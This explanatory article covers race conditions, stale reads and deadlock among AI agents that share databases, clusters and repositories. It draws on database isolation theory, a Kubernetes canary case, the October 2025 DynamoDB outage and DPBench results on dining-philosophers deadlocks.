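# Race conditions and conflicting writes among AI agents on shared systems

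## Shared state, transactions and the meaning of a correct result

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent steps run. Such faults can arise wherever several programs read and change the same data at the same time, and they now arise among AI agents that share a code repository, a database, a document or a cluster of servers. Even when each agent does its own job correctly, the shared data can end up in a state that nobody asked for. Database researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, and people discussing agents have adopted their vocabulary. Two examples, a bank balance and a hospital rota, introduce most of it.

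An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having a private context, which holds its instructions, its own output and every tool call with its result. New material is added at the end of the context, and existing material never changes. The agent can observe or change anything outside the context only through tool calls. A read returns a value without changing anything outside, while a write makes a change there. Shared state is any data or running system that more than one agent can read or change. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts even an agent's own mailbox as shared, because other agents can write to it by sending messages.

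Because an agent's context only grows, a value it has read stays there after another agent changes the original. The agent keeps relying on the old value, known as a stale read, until it reads again or is told of the change. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs an example from travel booking. A flight agent reads the trip date, 14 June, and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile the user, acting through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June. The flight agent then books the 14th, even though nothing has crashed and no component has malfunctioned. Agents are especially prone to stale reads because they take much longer to reason than to act. Yang and colleagues put a model's inference at seconds to minutes and the execution of a tool call at milliseconds, which leaves other agents plenty of time to change a value between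 the read and the action.

### One balance, two deposits

When both agents write to the same item, an agent that relies on a stale read can overwrite the other's work. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives a short numerical example, adapted here to two agents. An account holds 100. A payments agent has to add 30, and a refunds agent has to add 20.

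1. The payments agent reads the balance: 100.
2. The refunds agent reads the balance: 100.
3. The refunds agent adds 20 and writes 120.
4. The payments agent adds 30 to the 100 in its context and writes 130.

The account holds 130 instead of 150 because it is missing the refund, and neither agent has received an error. This is called a lost update, which happens when two agents read the same version of the data, both write to it, and the later write overwrites the earlier one.

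The damage depends on what sort of write it is. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a blind write, which sets a value without regard to the one it replaces, from a read-modify-write, whose effect builds on the old value. Overwriting a configuration key is a blind write, and so is deleting an entry. Appending to a list is a read-modify-write. Their practical test is repetition. A blind write is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether done once or several times, whereas two requests to create an entry create two entries. (Some updates that build on the old value also survive repetition, such as a partial update that merges new fields into a record. Lyu and colleagues play safe and class them as read-modify-writes.)

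The call "set the balance to 130" in step 4 depends on the old balance, which the agent had read into its context. The tool layer, the software between an agent and the system it acts on, may have no access to that context, so the call looks like a blind write. If the tool had offered "add 30" instead, the database could have read and updated the balance in a single step, and both deposits would have survived in either order.

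Concurrent operations can produce a wrong result even when each step is atomic, meaning that no other thread can interrupt it. The blog post *Race Condition vs. Data Race* gives the example of a money transfer in which every access to an account is atomic. The program reads the balance, checks that it covers the amount, credits the receiving account and debits the paying one. Suppose the paying account holds 100 and two transfers of 80 run at once. Both can pass the check before either debit happens, and the account ends at minus 60. An agent's tool calls can have the same problem, because a sequence of atomic calls may not itself be atomic.

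Terminology in this area was loose for a long time, and Netzer and Miller complained in *What Are Race Conditions?* that there was little agreement on what the term meant. They distinguished "general races", which occur in programs meant to give one definite result, from "data races", which occur in programs that only need certain stretches of code to run without interference. *A Taxonomy of Race Conditions* (1994) describes what the two have in common, and this broad sense is the useful one for agents: the same input gives different results because timing changes the order of access to shared resources.

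### Transactions and taking turns

A transaction groups reads and writes into one unit. It ends either by committing, which makes its writes permanent, or by aborting, which discards them. Papadimitriou (1979), in *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, simplified a transaction to three steps: an instantaneous reading of some items, a possibly lengthy private computation, and an instantaneous recording of results. The items read are the read set, and the items changed are the write set. This form fits language-model agents well. Khan's model of an agent operation (read, generate, write) has the same three steps, with inference as the lengthy computation.

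A run of several transactions is serializable if its outcome matches that of some run in which they went one after another. Papadimitriou describes users taking turns, in any order, with each finishing a whole transaction before the next begins. If the payments agent goes first, the balance goes from 100 to 130 to 150. If the refunds agent goes first, it goes from 100 to 120 to 150. Both orders end at 150, so the run that lost an update and ended at 130 was not serializable.

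Papadimitriou justifies serializability as the standard of correctness as follows. If each transaction, run by itself, leaves a consistent database consistent, then any sequence of them does too, and a serializable run ends in the same state as some such sequence. Programmers therefore don't have to consider how transactions might interact. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) explains that without this guarantee, they must check each transaction against every other that might run at the same time, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of transactions. This was not feasible at the Wisconsin court system, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries. It is even harder with agents, because they decide on their actions as they go, so there may be nothing to examine in advance.

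*Discussing "An optimality theory of concurrency control for databases"* (2019) describes Kung and Papadimitriou's finding that a scheduler with only syntactic information about transactions can do no better than serializability. Such a scheduler knows which items each transaction touches, but not what the values are for. A scheduler that knows more about their meaning may safely allow more interleavings.

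### Two doctors on call

Write skew, unlike a lost update, does not involve two writes to the same item. Ports and Grittner give the example of a hospital that requires at least one doctor to be on call. Alice and Bob are the only two on call. Two transactions each check whether at least two doctors are on call. If so, one transaction takes Alice off call and the other takes Bob off.

If the two transactions run one after the other, the second finds only one doctor on call and leaves the rota unchanged. If they run at the same time, both may read the rota before either writes to it. Both then find two doctors on call, one removes Alice, the other removes Bob, and no doctor is left on call. A check for colliding writes would detect no problem, because the transactions wrote to different rows and neither write was lost. This is write skew, in which two agents read overlapping sets of items,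 write to different items, and together break a rule that each alone would have kept. Berenson and colleagues give a banking example, in which either of two jointly held accounts may go below zero as long as their combined balance does not.

### The precedence-graph test

Trying out every serial order quickly becomes hopeless, because *n* transactions have *n*! orders. The usual test draws a graph instead. It has one node for each committed transaction, and an arrow from T1 to T2 wherever T1 has to come before T2 in an equivalent serial order. In the account that Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, gives of such graphs, an arrow from T1 to T2 has one of these grounds:

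- write-read: T2 read a value that T1 wrote;
- write-write: T2 replaced a value that T1 wrote;
- read-write: T1 read a value that T2 then replaced, so T1 did not see T2's work.

If the graph has no cycle, the run is serializable, and repeatedly removing a transaction with no incoming arrows gives the serial order. If the graph has a cycle, no order can follow all the arrows.

For the bank account, call the payments transaction P and the refunds transaction R. P read the balance of 100 before R replaced it with 120, so a read-write arrow runs from P to R. P then replaced R's 120 with 130, so a write-write arrow runs from R to P, completing a cycle. On the rota, the transaction that removed Alice read Bob's row before the other transaction changed it, and the transaction that removed Bob read Alice's row before that row changed. Each transaction must therefore come before the other, so the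 two read-write arrows also form a cycle.

A transaction that looks up all doctors on call has, in effect, also read the rows that did not match and those that do not exist yet. If another transaction then adds a matching doctor, the search result is out of date and the graph needs a read-write arrow, even though the new row was never in the results. An agent that searches a whole repository before changing one file therefore has a large read set.

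The test can reject harmless runs. Suppose T1 reads *x*, T2 overwrites *x* without reading it, T1 writes *x*, and T3 overwrites *x* without reading it. T1 and T2 form a cycle, so the test rejects the run. Yet running the transactions in the order T1, T2, T3 would have shown T1 the same value and left the same final value, since T3 overwrites both earlier writes. Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether any serial order would give the same outcome is NP-complete, which most probably rules out an efficient method. Systems therefore use stricter rules that are quick to check and accept that they will sometimes reject a harmless run.

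### Isolation levels

Few databases enforce serializability by default. They offer isolation levels, each of which guarantees that certain kinds of interference between transactions cannot occur. Read committed guarantees little more than that a transaction never reads data another has written but not yet committed (a dirty read). Snapshot isolation is considerably stronger. Each transaction reads from a fixed snapshot of the database taken at its start, and may commit only if no overlapping transaction has already committed a change to an item it also wrote. Serializable is the strongest of these levels. Databases commonly implement it with two-phase locking, which holds locks on the data a transaction uses, or with optimistic concurrency control, which checks before a transaction commits that nothing it read has changed.

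The table follows the comparison by Berenson and colleagues. A non-repeatable read occurs when a transaction reads an item twice and finds it changed. A phantom occurs when a transaction repeats a search and finds a different set of matches. Read skew occurs when a transaction sees a mixture of old and new values. For example, suppose two accounts hold 50 each. One transaction reads the first account, another moves 40 from the first to the second, and the first transaction then reads 90 in the second. It calculates a total of 140, although the two accounts never held more than 100 together.

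| Isolation level | Dirty read | Lost update | Non-repeatable read | Read skew | Phantom | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | prevented | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Repeatable read (with locks) | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented | possible | prevented |
| Snapshot isolation | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented | sometimes possible | possible |
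| Serializable | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented | prevented |

For example, suppose a rule limits a set of tasks to a total of 8 hours. Two transactions each read a total of 7 hours and add a 1-hour task. Rereading either transaction's snapshot would show no change in the set, and the two inserted different rows, so snapshot isolation lets both commit, bringing the total to 9 hours.

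The names of isolation levels don't reliably indicate what the levels guarantee. The American standard for SQL, the common database language, described its levels through dirty reads, non-repeatable reads and phantoms. Avoiding all three does not guarantee serializability, though many readers thought it did. Berenson and colleagues showed that snapshot isolation avoids all three, read literally, and still permits write skew. PostgreSQL users who asked for "serializable" before version 9.1 received snapshot isolation, as Ports and Grittner recount; PostgreSQL now offers it as "repeatable read". Adya instead defined levels by the cycles they forbid. The weakest rules out cycles made only of write-write arrows, the next also rules out cycles made of write-write and write-read arrows, and serializability rules out every cycle.

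Which isolation level a system needs is disputed. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) defends the choice to offer only snapshot isolation in a distributed database. Reads far outnumber writes, so the database aborts far fewer transactions if it aborts them only when their writes collide. According to the paper, customers build correct applications once they have tools to force a collision where concurrent transactions could break a rule. On the hospital rota, for instance, every transaction could also update one common row. Ports and Grittner argue that users must first notice that a rule is at risk, and that many can't. They also measured the overhead of PostgreSQL's serializable mode at under 7 percent relative to snapshot isolation. Their argument seems stronger for agents that improvise their queries. PostgreSQL and many other databases default to read committed, which is weaker than either side prefers,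 and Postgres Pro warns in its teaching material that this level can lose updates.

### What a serializable result can still get wrong

Papadimitriou's argument assumes that each transaction is correct when run alone. If an agent deletes the wrong table, running the transactions serially doesn't fix the mistake. The tasks may also conflict. If one agent is told to set a limit to 100 and another to set it to 500, the run is serializable whichever write comes last, but one of the two principals won't get the limit they wanted. Even sensible tasks may give different results in different orders, and serializability accepts the result of any serial order. For example, if a balance starts at 100, doubling it and then adding 100 gives 300, while adding 100 and then doubling it gives 400.

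Khan's flight booking is a subtler case because it is serializable. Running the flight agent first and the date change second would give the same result, a booking for the 14th and a trip on the 21st. The graph has a single arrow. A careful date-changing agent would also search for existing bookings to move, and would find none because the flight agent has not finished. That search adds an arrow in the other direction, which creates a cycle, so a serializable database would not commit both transactions. Serializability keeps bookings matched to the trip date only if every transaction itself preserves that match. Khan's remedy is a stronger requirement, that nothing an agent has read may change before it writes.

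Some of the information an agent relies on is outside the database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks stock levels, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval before it places an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is reasoning, the database can still commit the purchase in correct serial order, because it orders only operations on its own data. The paper proposes a stricter standard, which requires every value the agent reasoned from to still hold at the moment the write takes effect.

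The guarantee also covers only the operations inside a transaction. If each tool call is a separate transaction, the two deposits still lose 20 even in a serializable database, because "read the balance", "read the balance", "write 120" and "write 130" are four small transactions that did run one after another. Lyu and colleagues therefore apply serializability to whole agent runs. The final state must match what running the agents one at a time in some order would have produced, and every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order. Yang and colleagues point out that undoing such a large unit discards a lot of inference.

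## How concurrent AI agents reach states that none of them intended

Within a few seconds, two agents can produce a result that they could not have produced by running one after the other, in either order. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of servers. For each program, Kubernetes keeps a deployment, which is a record of which image (the packaged software) to run and how many copies to keep running.

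The first agent had a repair task from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's benchmark of operations incidents. A faulty rollout had put the wrong image on three deployments (geo, profile and reservation), and the agent had to find them all and restore the correct image. The second agent had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial deployment that would later receive a small share of real traffic. It had to read which image geo was using and create a deployment, geo-canary, with the same image and no running copies yet.

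1. At 0 seconds the bad image is already on geo. The repair agent lists the deployments and finds the three faulty ones.
2. At 4.5 seconds the canary agent reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds the canary agent creates geo-canary with the bad image. The repair agent's list is now out of date.
4. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent puts the correct image on geo and the other two deployments.

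Both agents then reported success, but geo-canary still had the bad image. It had no running copies, so it would trigger no alarm until the next release sent real traffic to it.

Running the two agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary agent would have copied the correct image. If the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four faulty deployments instead of three and repaired them all.

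The precedence graph has two read-write arrows. The repair agent listed the deployments before geo-canary existed, so it has to come before the canary agent. The canary agent read geo's image before the repair agent replaced it, so the canary agent has to come before the repair agent. The two arrows form a cycle, as they did for the doctors on call. This is write skew, and snapshot isolation would have let both agents commit, because they wrote to different deployments.

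Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, since every read returned the true state of the cluster at that moment. That seems slightly too strong, because the repair agent's closing check listed geo-canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at its image. Noticing the canary would still have depended on luck, because it could have appeared after the closing check.

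Agents can't always catch the problem by rereading. The canary agent created its deployment at 6.1 seconds, two seconds before geo's image changed, so if it had checked geo again just before the write, the value it relied on would still have been current. The repair agent, by contrast, would have found the canary if it had listed the deployments again just before its repairs.

Lyu and colleagues wrote the canary task to conflict with the benchmark's repair task, so the case shows how the fault arises but not how often in ordinary use.

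### Why separate write sets did not help

A common precaution is to give each agent its own items to change. Lyu and colleagues cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which instructs teams of agents to work on separate sets of files. The two agents on the cluster already divided their work this way, since one changed only existing deployments and the other only created a new one. Dividing the writes prevents lost updates, because no item has two writers, but it doesn't prevent write skew, which depends on what the agents read.

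In a coding example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads utils.py and writes code in main.py that calls the function f_A, while another agent renames that function to func_A in utils.py. Each file has only one writer, yet main.py now calls a function that no longer exists. If the second agent searched for callers before the first one saved main.py, neither saw the other's change, and the graph again has a cycle.

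Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, measured how often agents with separate write sets rely on outdated reads. Four agents planned a data pipeline together. Each wrote only the document for its own component (ingestion, transformation, storage or monitoring) but read all four, since the storage plan, for example, had to match the output format in the transformation plan. In 40 trials without any check for changes, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from an agent that had read an outdated version of another component's document. The high figure is less surprising given that the agents worked in parallel steps and kept revising the documents. It does not measure how many design mistakes resulted.

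### What makes agents prone to this

Ordinary programs can run into the same faults, but their transactions usually finish in milliseconds. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan points out that database theory assumes a transaction protects what it has read, with a lock or a snapshot, for a limited time. An agent's inference has no fixed time limit, and the data it reads usually has no such protection. An agent may also go through many rounds of inference between a read and the write that depends on it. In the S-Bus experiments, Khan put the average step at about 5.4 seconds, so an agent that relied on something it had read 15 steps earlier was using information about 81 seconds old. Those tasks were short, whereas Lyu and colleagues note that some agents run for hours or even days.

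Agents also read far more than they change. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, classified the actions in 143,209 runs of coding agents. On a set of 110 Python tasks, Claude Opus 5 took an average of 47.6 actions per run. About 28% of its actions read files and 13% changed them, which comes to roughly 13 reads and 6 changes. Searches and directory listings come on top of that. (The counts are approximate, because the rule-based classifier agreed with a panel of six language models on the type of action in only 82% of a test sample.)

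More reasoning increases an agent's exposure because the agent relies on more items and leaves more time for them to change. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest to the highest setting in Claude Code, the average run grew from 31 actions to 54. About 13 of the extra actions explored or read the repository.

*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes stale reads that occurred while Meiklejohn was building an app with several instances of Claude Code. The instances' contexts filled with outdated information because they received no notice of changes. One agent "fixed" a bug by reverting a change that another had made on purpose. Two instances each created a database migration (a numbered file of changes to the database's structure) and gave it the number 267. The files had different contents but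 the same name, and the second silently overwrote the first. Presumably each agent had looked for the highest existing number and found 266.

A database can record which rows a transaction has read because every read goes through it. The tool layer around an agent often has a much less complete record, because the agent can also read files with shell commands or short Python scripts, which come with no list of the files they open. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made about 90% of its recognized file reads with a dedicated reading tool, while GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made none that way. A tool layer that logged only calls to the dedicated tool would have recorded most of Claude's reads and none of GPT-5.5's.

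Even a complete log of requests doesn't show when an agent reuses a value it has already read. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on the S-Bus server, which logged every request for a shared document, Khan found that 73.9% of the agents' references to shared documents in a given step reused content already in the conversation, without a new request in that step. A log of the whole session also includes earlier requests, and it contained 99.8% of the documents that agents said they had used. But agents overstated what they had used, and after allowing for this, Khan estimates that the log covered less than 70% of genuine uses.

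The last difficulty is that many agents work on systems that can't be copied. A database can give each transaction its own snapshot and keep its changes private until it commits. Lyu and colleagues point out that a running cluster can do neither, and nor can a production database that agents write to directly or an outside company's service. When the canary agent created its deployment, the deployment immediately existed for everyone.

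Giving each coding agent its own copy of the files may not prevent conflicts, because the agents' programs still share a machine. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents that were rebuilding the same program and each deleted and recreated the directory /tmp/t1 for its own test data. The directory was not part of the code they were writing, but each agent could destroy the other's tests halfway through.

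### The chance that something has changed

A simple formula shows how much the time and the breadth of reading matter. Suppose an agent relies on *k* items, and others change each item at an average rate *r*, at random moments. The chance that one particular item is still unchanged after time *T* is exp(−*rT*). If the items change independently of one another, the chance that all *k* are unchanged is the product of *k* such terms, or exp(−*krT*). The chance that at least one is stale is therefore

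P = 1 − exp(−*krT*).

Suppose an agent has read 20 files, and others change each file once an hour on average. After five minutes, or one twelfth of an hour, *krT* is 20 × 1 × 1/12, or about 1.67, and the chance that at least one file is stale is about 81%. After ten milliseconds, that chance is about 0.006%. The table gives the same calculation for other intervals.

| Time since reading | One file | 20 files |
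|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 28% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | over 99.99% |

Only the product *krT* matters, so reading half as many files helps as much as finishing in half the time. With 20 files, the chance passes 50% after about two minutes. Adding agents raises *r*. If each agent changes a given file at the same rate, going from two agents to five quadruples *r*, because each agent then has four others changing its files instead of one.

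The formula assumes that the agent reads everything at the start. If it reads the 20 files at an even pace over the five minutes, the reads are on average two and a half minutes old at the end, and the chance that at least one is stale falls to about 57%. The formula also assumes that files change independently, which can matter more. Changes to a repository often come in groups, for example when someone renames a function and updates every file that uses it. If all 20 files always changed together, once an hour, the chance would be 8%, the same as for a single file. Files also change at different rates, and the sum of those rates then replaces *kr*. One file that changes every five minutes would by itself give a 63% chance of a stale read after five minutes.

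Overlapping work is common enough for these risks to matter. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) made by coding agents. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request to the same repository. This doesn't give a value for *r*, since two open pull requests may change different files, and a pull request can stay open long after the agent has finished.

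A change to a file also may not matter to the agent's task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it to official use. If someone then adds an audit entry to the record, the agent's copy of the record is stale, but the snapshot is still fit to promote. If the validation result changes to "failed", the copy is also stale, and the agent should not promote the snapshot.

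Zheng and colleagues also measured the difference on a real database. Scripted agents waited 0.3 seconds between reading and writing, while sixteen other programs each made an average of 20 changes a second at random moments. When 10% of those changes were harmless, a change occurred during the wait in 74% of attempts, and 66% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. When half of the changes were harmless, a change still occurred during the wait in 72% of attempts, but only 38.5% ended in an unsafe write. The formula estimates how often something changes, so to estimate how often something goes wrong, *r* should count only the changes that would affect the agent's decision.

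How often agents produce results based on stale reads varies greatly with the task. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o on three kinds of task. Such results appeared in 1% of sessions where agents planned and then executed, 35% where they triaged, and 100% where they edited and reviewed. Khan designed the first and last workloads to be extreme, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the task but give little indication of a typical rate. In a separate S-Bus experiment, with 600 trials in which each agent owned its own document, Khan found no loss of quality from stale reads. A language-model judge rated every result coherent, whether the agents had worked from current or outdated versions.

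Yang and colleagues treat many failures in agent teams as concurrency failures, where others blame poor communication. The formula can't show whether they are right, because it establishes only that agents have ample opportunity to act on stale information.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Slow inference makes this fault likely, but any long delay between a check and a write can cause it. In one case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), conventional programs with no language model brought down DynamoDB, a large database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

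Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which AWS maintains automatically with two kinds of program, the Planner and the Enactors. The Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic for each endpoint (a name through which customers reach the service). For reliability, three Enactors run independently in different locations, and any of them may apply a plan.

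AWS had taken precautions against conflicts between Enactors. Each Enactor updated an endpoint in a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of two plans there. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor also checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. But it checked only once, before working through the whole list of endpoints, which normally took little time.

Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the following happened in the Northern Virginia region:

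1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it newer than the last one applied, and began work. It ran into unusually long delays and had to retry its update on several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
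5. At about the same time the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and applied its old plan there, overwriting the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
6. The clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age, although the main endpoint was now using it.

Deleting the plan removed every address from the endpoint's DNS record. From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region found no address and could not open new connections. The automation couldn't repair this because losing the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers traced the problem to the DNS records by 12:38 a.m. and had restored them by hand by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as cached copies of the empty record expired.

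Running the two Enactors one after the other, in either order, would not have emptied the record. If the delayed Enactor had finished before the second started, the second would have replaced the old plan with the new one, and the clean-up would have deleted a plan that nothing was using. If the second had finished before the delayed one started, the delayed one would have found a newer plan in place and stopped. Each update was a proper transaction, but the check that justified it happened outside the transaction, as an agent's reads usually do. Comparing the plans' ages again inside each update would have kept the old plan off the endpoint.

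The main difference from the agents' case is that the delay was unusual. AWS describes the conflict as an unlikely interaction, which required one program to be exceptionally slow and another to run a clean-up at a bad time. An agent that reads, reasons for several minutes and then writes has a comparable delay every time.

Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, which depended on DynamoDB to keep track of its machines, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. the next day, well after the repair. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said that, before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

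## Locks, leases and deadlock

In the DynamoDB outage, one Enactor checked its plan and then took so long to apply it that another Enactor installed a newer plan in the meantime. A lock can prevent this. While one program holds a lock on an item, any program whose access would conflict has to wait until the holder releases it. If the slow Enactor had held a lock from its check to its last update, the fast one could not have started. But one slow Enactor would then have held up all three, and AWS ran three so that the service could keep working if one had trouble. Locking usually involves this tradeoff, because it keeps results correct by making programs wait.

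### Two-phase locking

*Two Phase Locking*, a textbook chapter, describes two types of locks. A transaction takes a read lock before it reads an item and a write lock before it changes one. Any number of transactions can hold read locks on the same item at once, but while one transaction holds a write lock, no other transaction can hold either type of lock on that item.

Locking every item does not by itself make a run serializable, because a transaction may release its locks too early. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (1976), showed that a transaction must not take a new lock once it has released one. Two-phase locking follows this rule:

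1. The transaction locks each item before using it. If another transaction holds a conflicting lock, it waits.
2. It goes on collecting locks as it needs them and releases none (the growing phase).
3. Once it has every lock it will need, it may start releasing them, and from then on it takes no more (the shrinking phase).

In strict two-phase locking, a transaction holds its locks until it commits or aborts, so no other transaction can read a value that an abort later undoes.

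The rule works because it prevents cycles in the precedence graph. An arrow from T1 to T2 means that both used the same item, T1 used it first, and at least one of them changed it. T2 could therefore lock the item only after T1 had released it. T2 was still collecting locks at that point, so T1's first release came before T2's. First releases come later and later along any chain of arrows, so the chain can never return to its starting point. With no cycles, the run is serializable, and the order of first releases is an equivalent serial order.

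Lecture slides from Stanford mention the alternative of letting the transactions run, recording the graph, and checking it for cycles at the end of the day. With agents, that would often be too late, since others may already have acted on the result.

Locking the deployments that an agent's search found doesn't prevent a new matching deployment from being added. Eswaran and colleagues argued that a transaction must lock a logical part of the database, described by a condition such as "all doctors on call", so that the lock also covers records added later.

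With such locks, the two agents on the Kubernetes cluster would have run as follows:

1. At 0 seconds the repair agent lists the deployments and takes a read lock on the whole list.
2. At 4.5 seconds the canary agent reads geo's image and takes a read lock on geo. Two read locks don't conflict.
3. At 6.1 seconds the canary agent tries to create geo-canary. This would change the list, so it has to wait for the repair agent.
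4. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent tries to correct geo's image. The canary agent still holds a read lock on geo, so the repair agent has to wait too.

The bad image never reaches geo-canary, but neither agent can continue. The system has to abort one of them and rerun it after the other finishes. The result is correct whichever agent goes first, but the aborted agent has to repeat its inference.

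### Why locking each call is not enough

A tool layer can easily take a lock at the start of each tool call and release it at the end. This doesn't protect the two deposits in the first example, because the agents hold no locks while they reason between calls, so both can read 100 before either writes. Each agent also takes a new lock after releasing one, which two-phase locking forbids.

To prevent other agents from changing data between its read and its write, an agent has to hold its lock the whole time, including during inference. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents then hold locks for minutes, where databases hold them for milliseconds, and that they lock many items because they read so widely. They add that deadlocks become routine. Yang and colleagues also consider blocking for this long unacceptable.

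If both agents hold a read lock on the balance when they try to write, they deadlock, because each needs a write lock and must wait for the other to release its read lock. An agent that expects to change an item should therefore take the write lock before reading it. The second agent then waits before reading, sees 130 instead of 100, and writes 150.

### The four conditions for deadlock

Deadlock is a standstill in which each agent waits for something another holds. It requires four conditions at once, often called the Coffman conditions:

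- **Mutual exclusion:** at least one of the items can't be shared, so agents have to take turns.
- **Hold and wait:** an agent keeps the locks it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nobody can take a lock away from its holder.
- **Circular wait:** each agent in a circle waits for a lock that the next one holds.

Removing any one of the conditions necessary for deadlock prevents it. A fixed lock order removes circular wait. All the locks are numbered, and every agent takes them only in increasing order, so a waiting agent is always waiting for a lock with a higher number than any it holds. In a circle of waiting agents, each agent's highest lock number would have to be greater than the previous agent's. Going all the way around the circle, the first agent's highest lock number would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

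Suppose every agent on the cluster had to lock the list of deployments before locking any single deployment. The canary agent intends to add to the list, so it would request a write lock on the list before reading geo. It would have to wait until the repair agent finished, and would then read the correct image.

Taking locks in numerical order works here because the canary agent's task specified from the start that it would create a deployment. Agents often discover what they need only as they work. An agent that holds lock 7 and finds that it also needs lock 3 has to release everything from 7 upwards, take lock 3, and reread whatever may have changed. Taking all locks at once removes the hold-and-wait condition, but the agent must still know in advance which locks it needs, and a cautious agent would lock far more than it uses.

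Databases usually allow deadlocks to occur and then break them. They record which transaction is waiting for which, look for a cycle, and abort one transaction in it. The abort forces that transaction to release its locks, which removes the no-preemption condition that deadlock requires. An aborted transaction loses a few milliseconds of work, whereas an aborted agent may lose several minutes of inference.

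### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language-model agents on the standard textbook deadlock, Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step an agent may grab its left fork, grab its right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If two agents grab the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An agent that gets both forks eats at the end of the step, and the software puts both forks back.

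A run lasts at most 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock if, at the end of any step, every fork is taken and no agent holds two, or if the steps run out before every agent has eaten its target number of meals. Under the standard instructions, the agents are warned about deadlock and asked to avoid it, but not told how.

| Player | Runs | Deadlock, all acting at once | 95% interval | Deadlock, one acting at a time |
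|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0% |

If all five agents reason alike and reach for the left fork, they deadlock on the first step. Random players have a low deadlock rate because they rarely all do the same thing, and they sometimes put a fork down for no reason, which ends a standoff. That low rate doesn't indicate skill, since they ate only 0.303 meals per step in total, compared with 0.446 for GPT-5.2.

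Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of the runs where agents acted one at a time, even though seeing what the previous agent did should make the problem easy. It chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and most of its failed runs ran out of time while agents held one fork. These failures hardly count as deadlocks under the four-condition definition, since any agent could have put its fork down.

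Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst, and changed the circumstances.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all acting at once | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| Rules only, with no stated goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last 3 steps | 20 | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last 5 steps | 20 | 90.0% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
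| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict the neighbors' moves | 20 | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| A grab-order rule | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents and ten forks | 30 | 10.0% | 1.111 |

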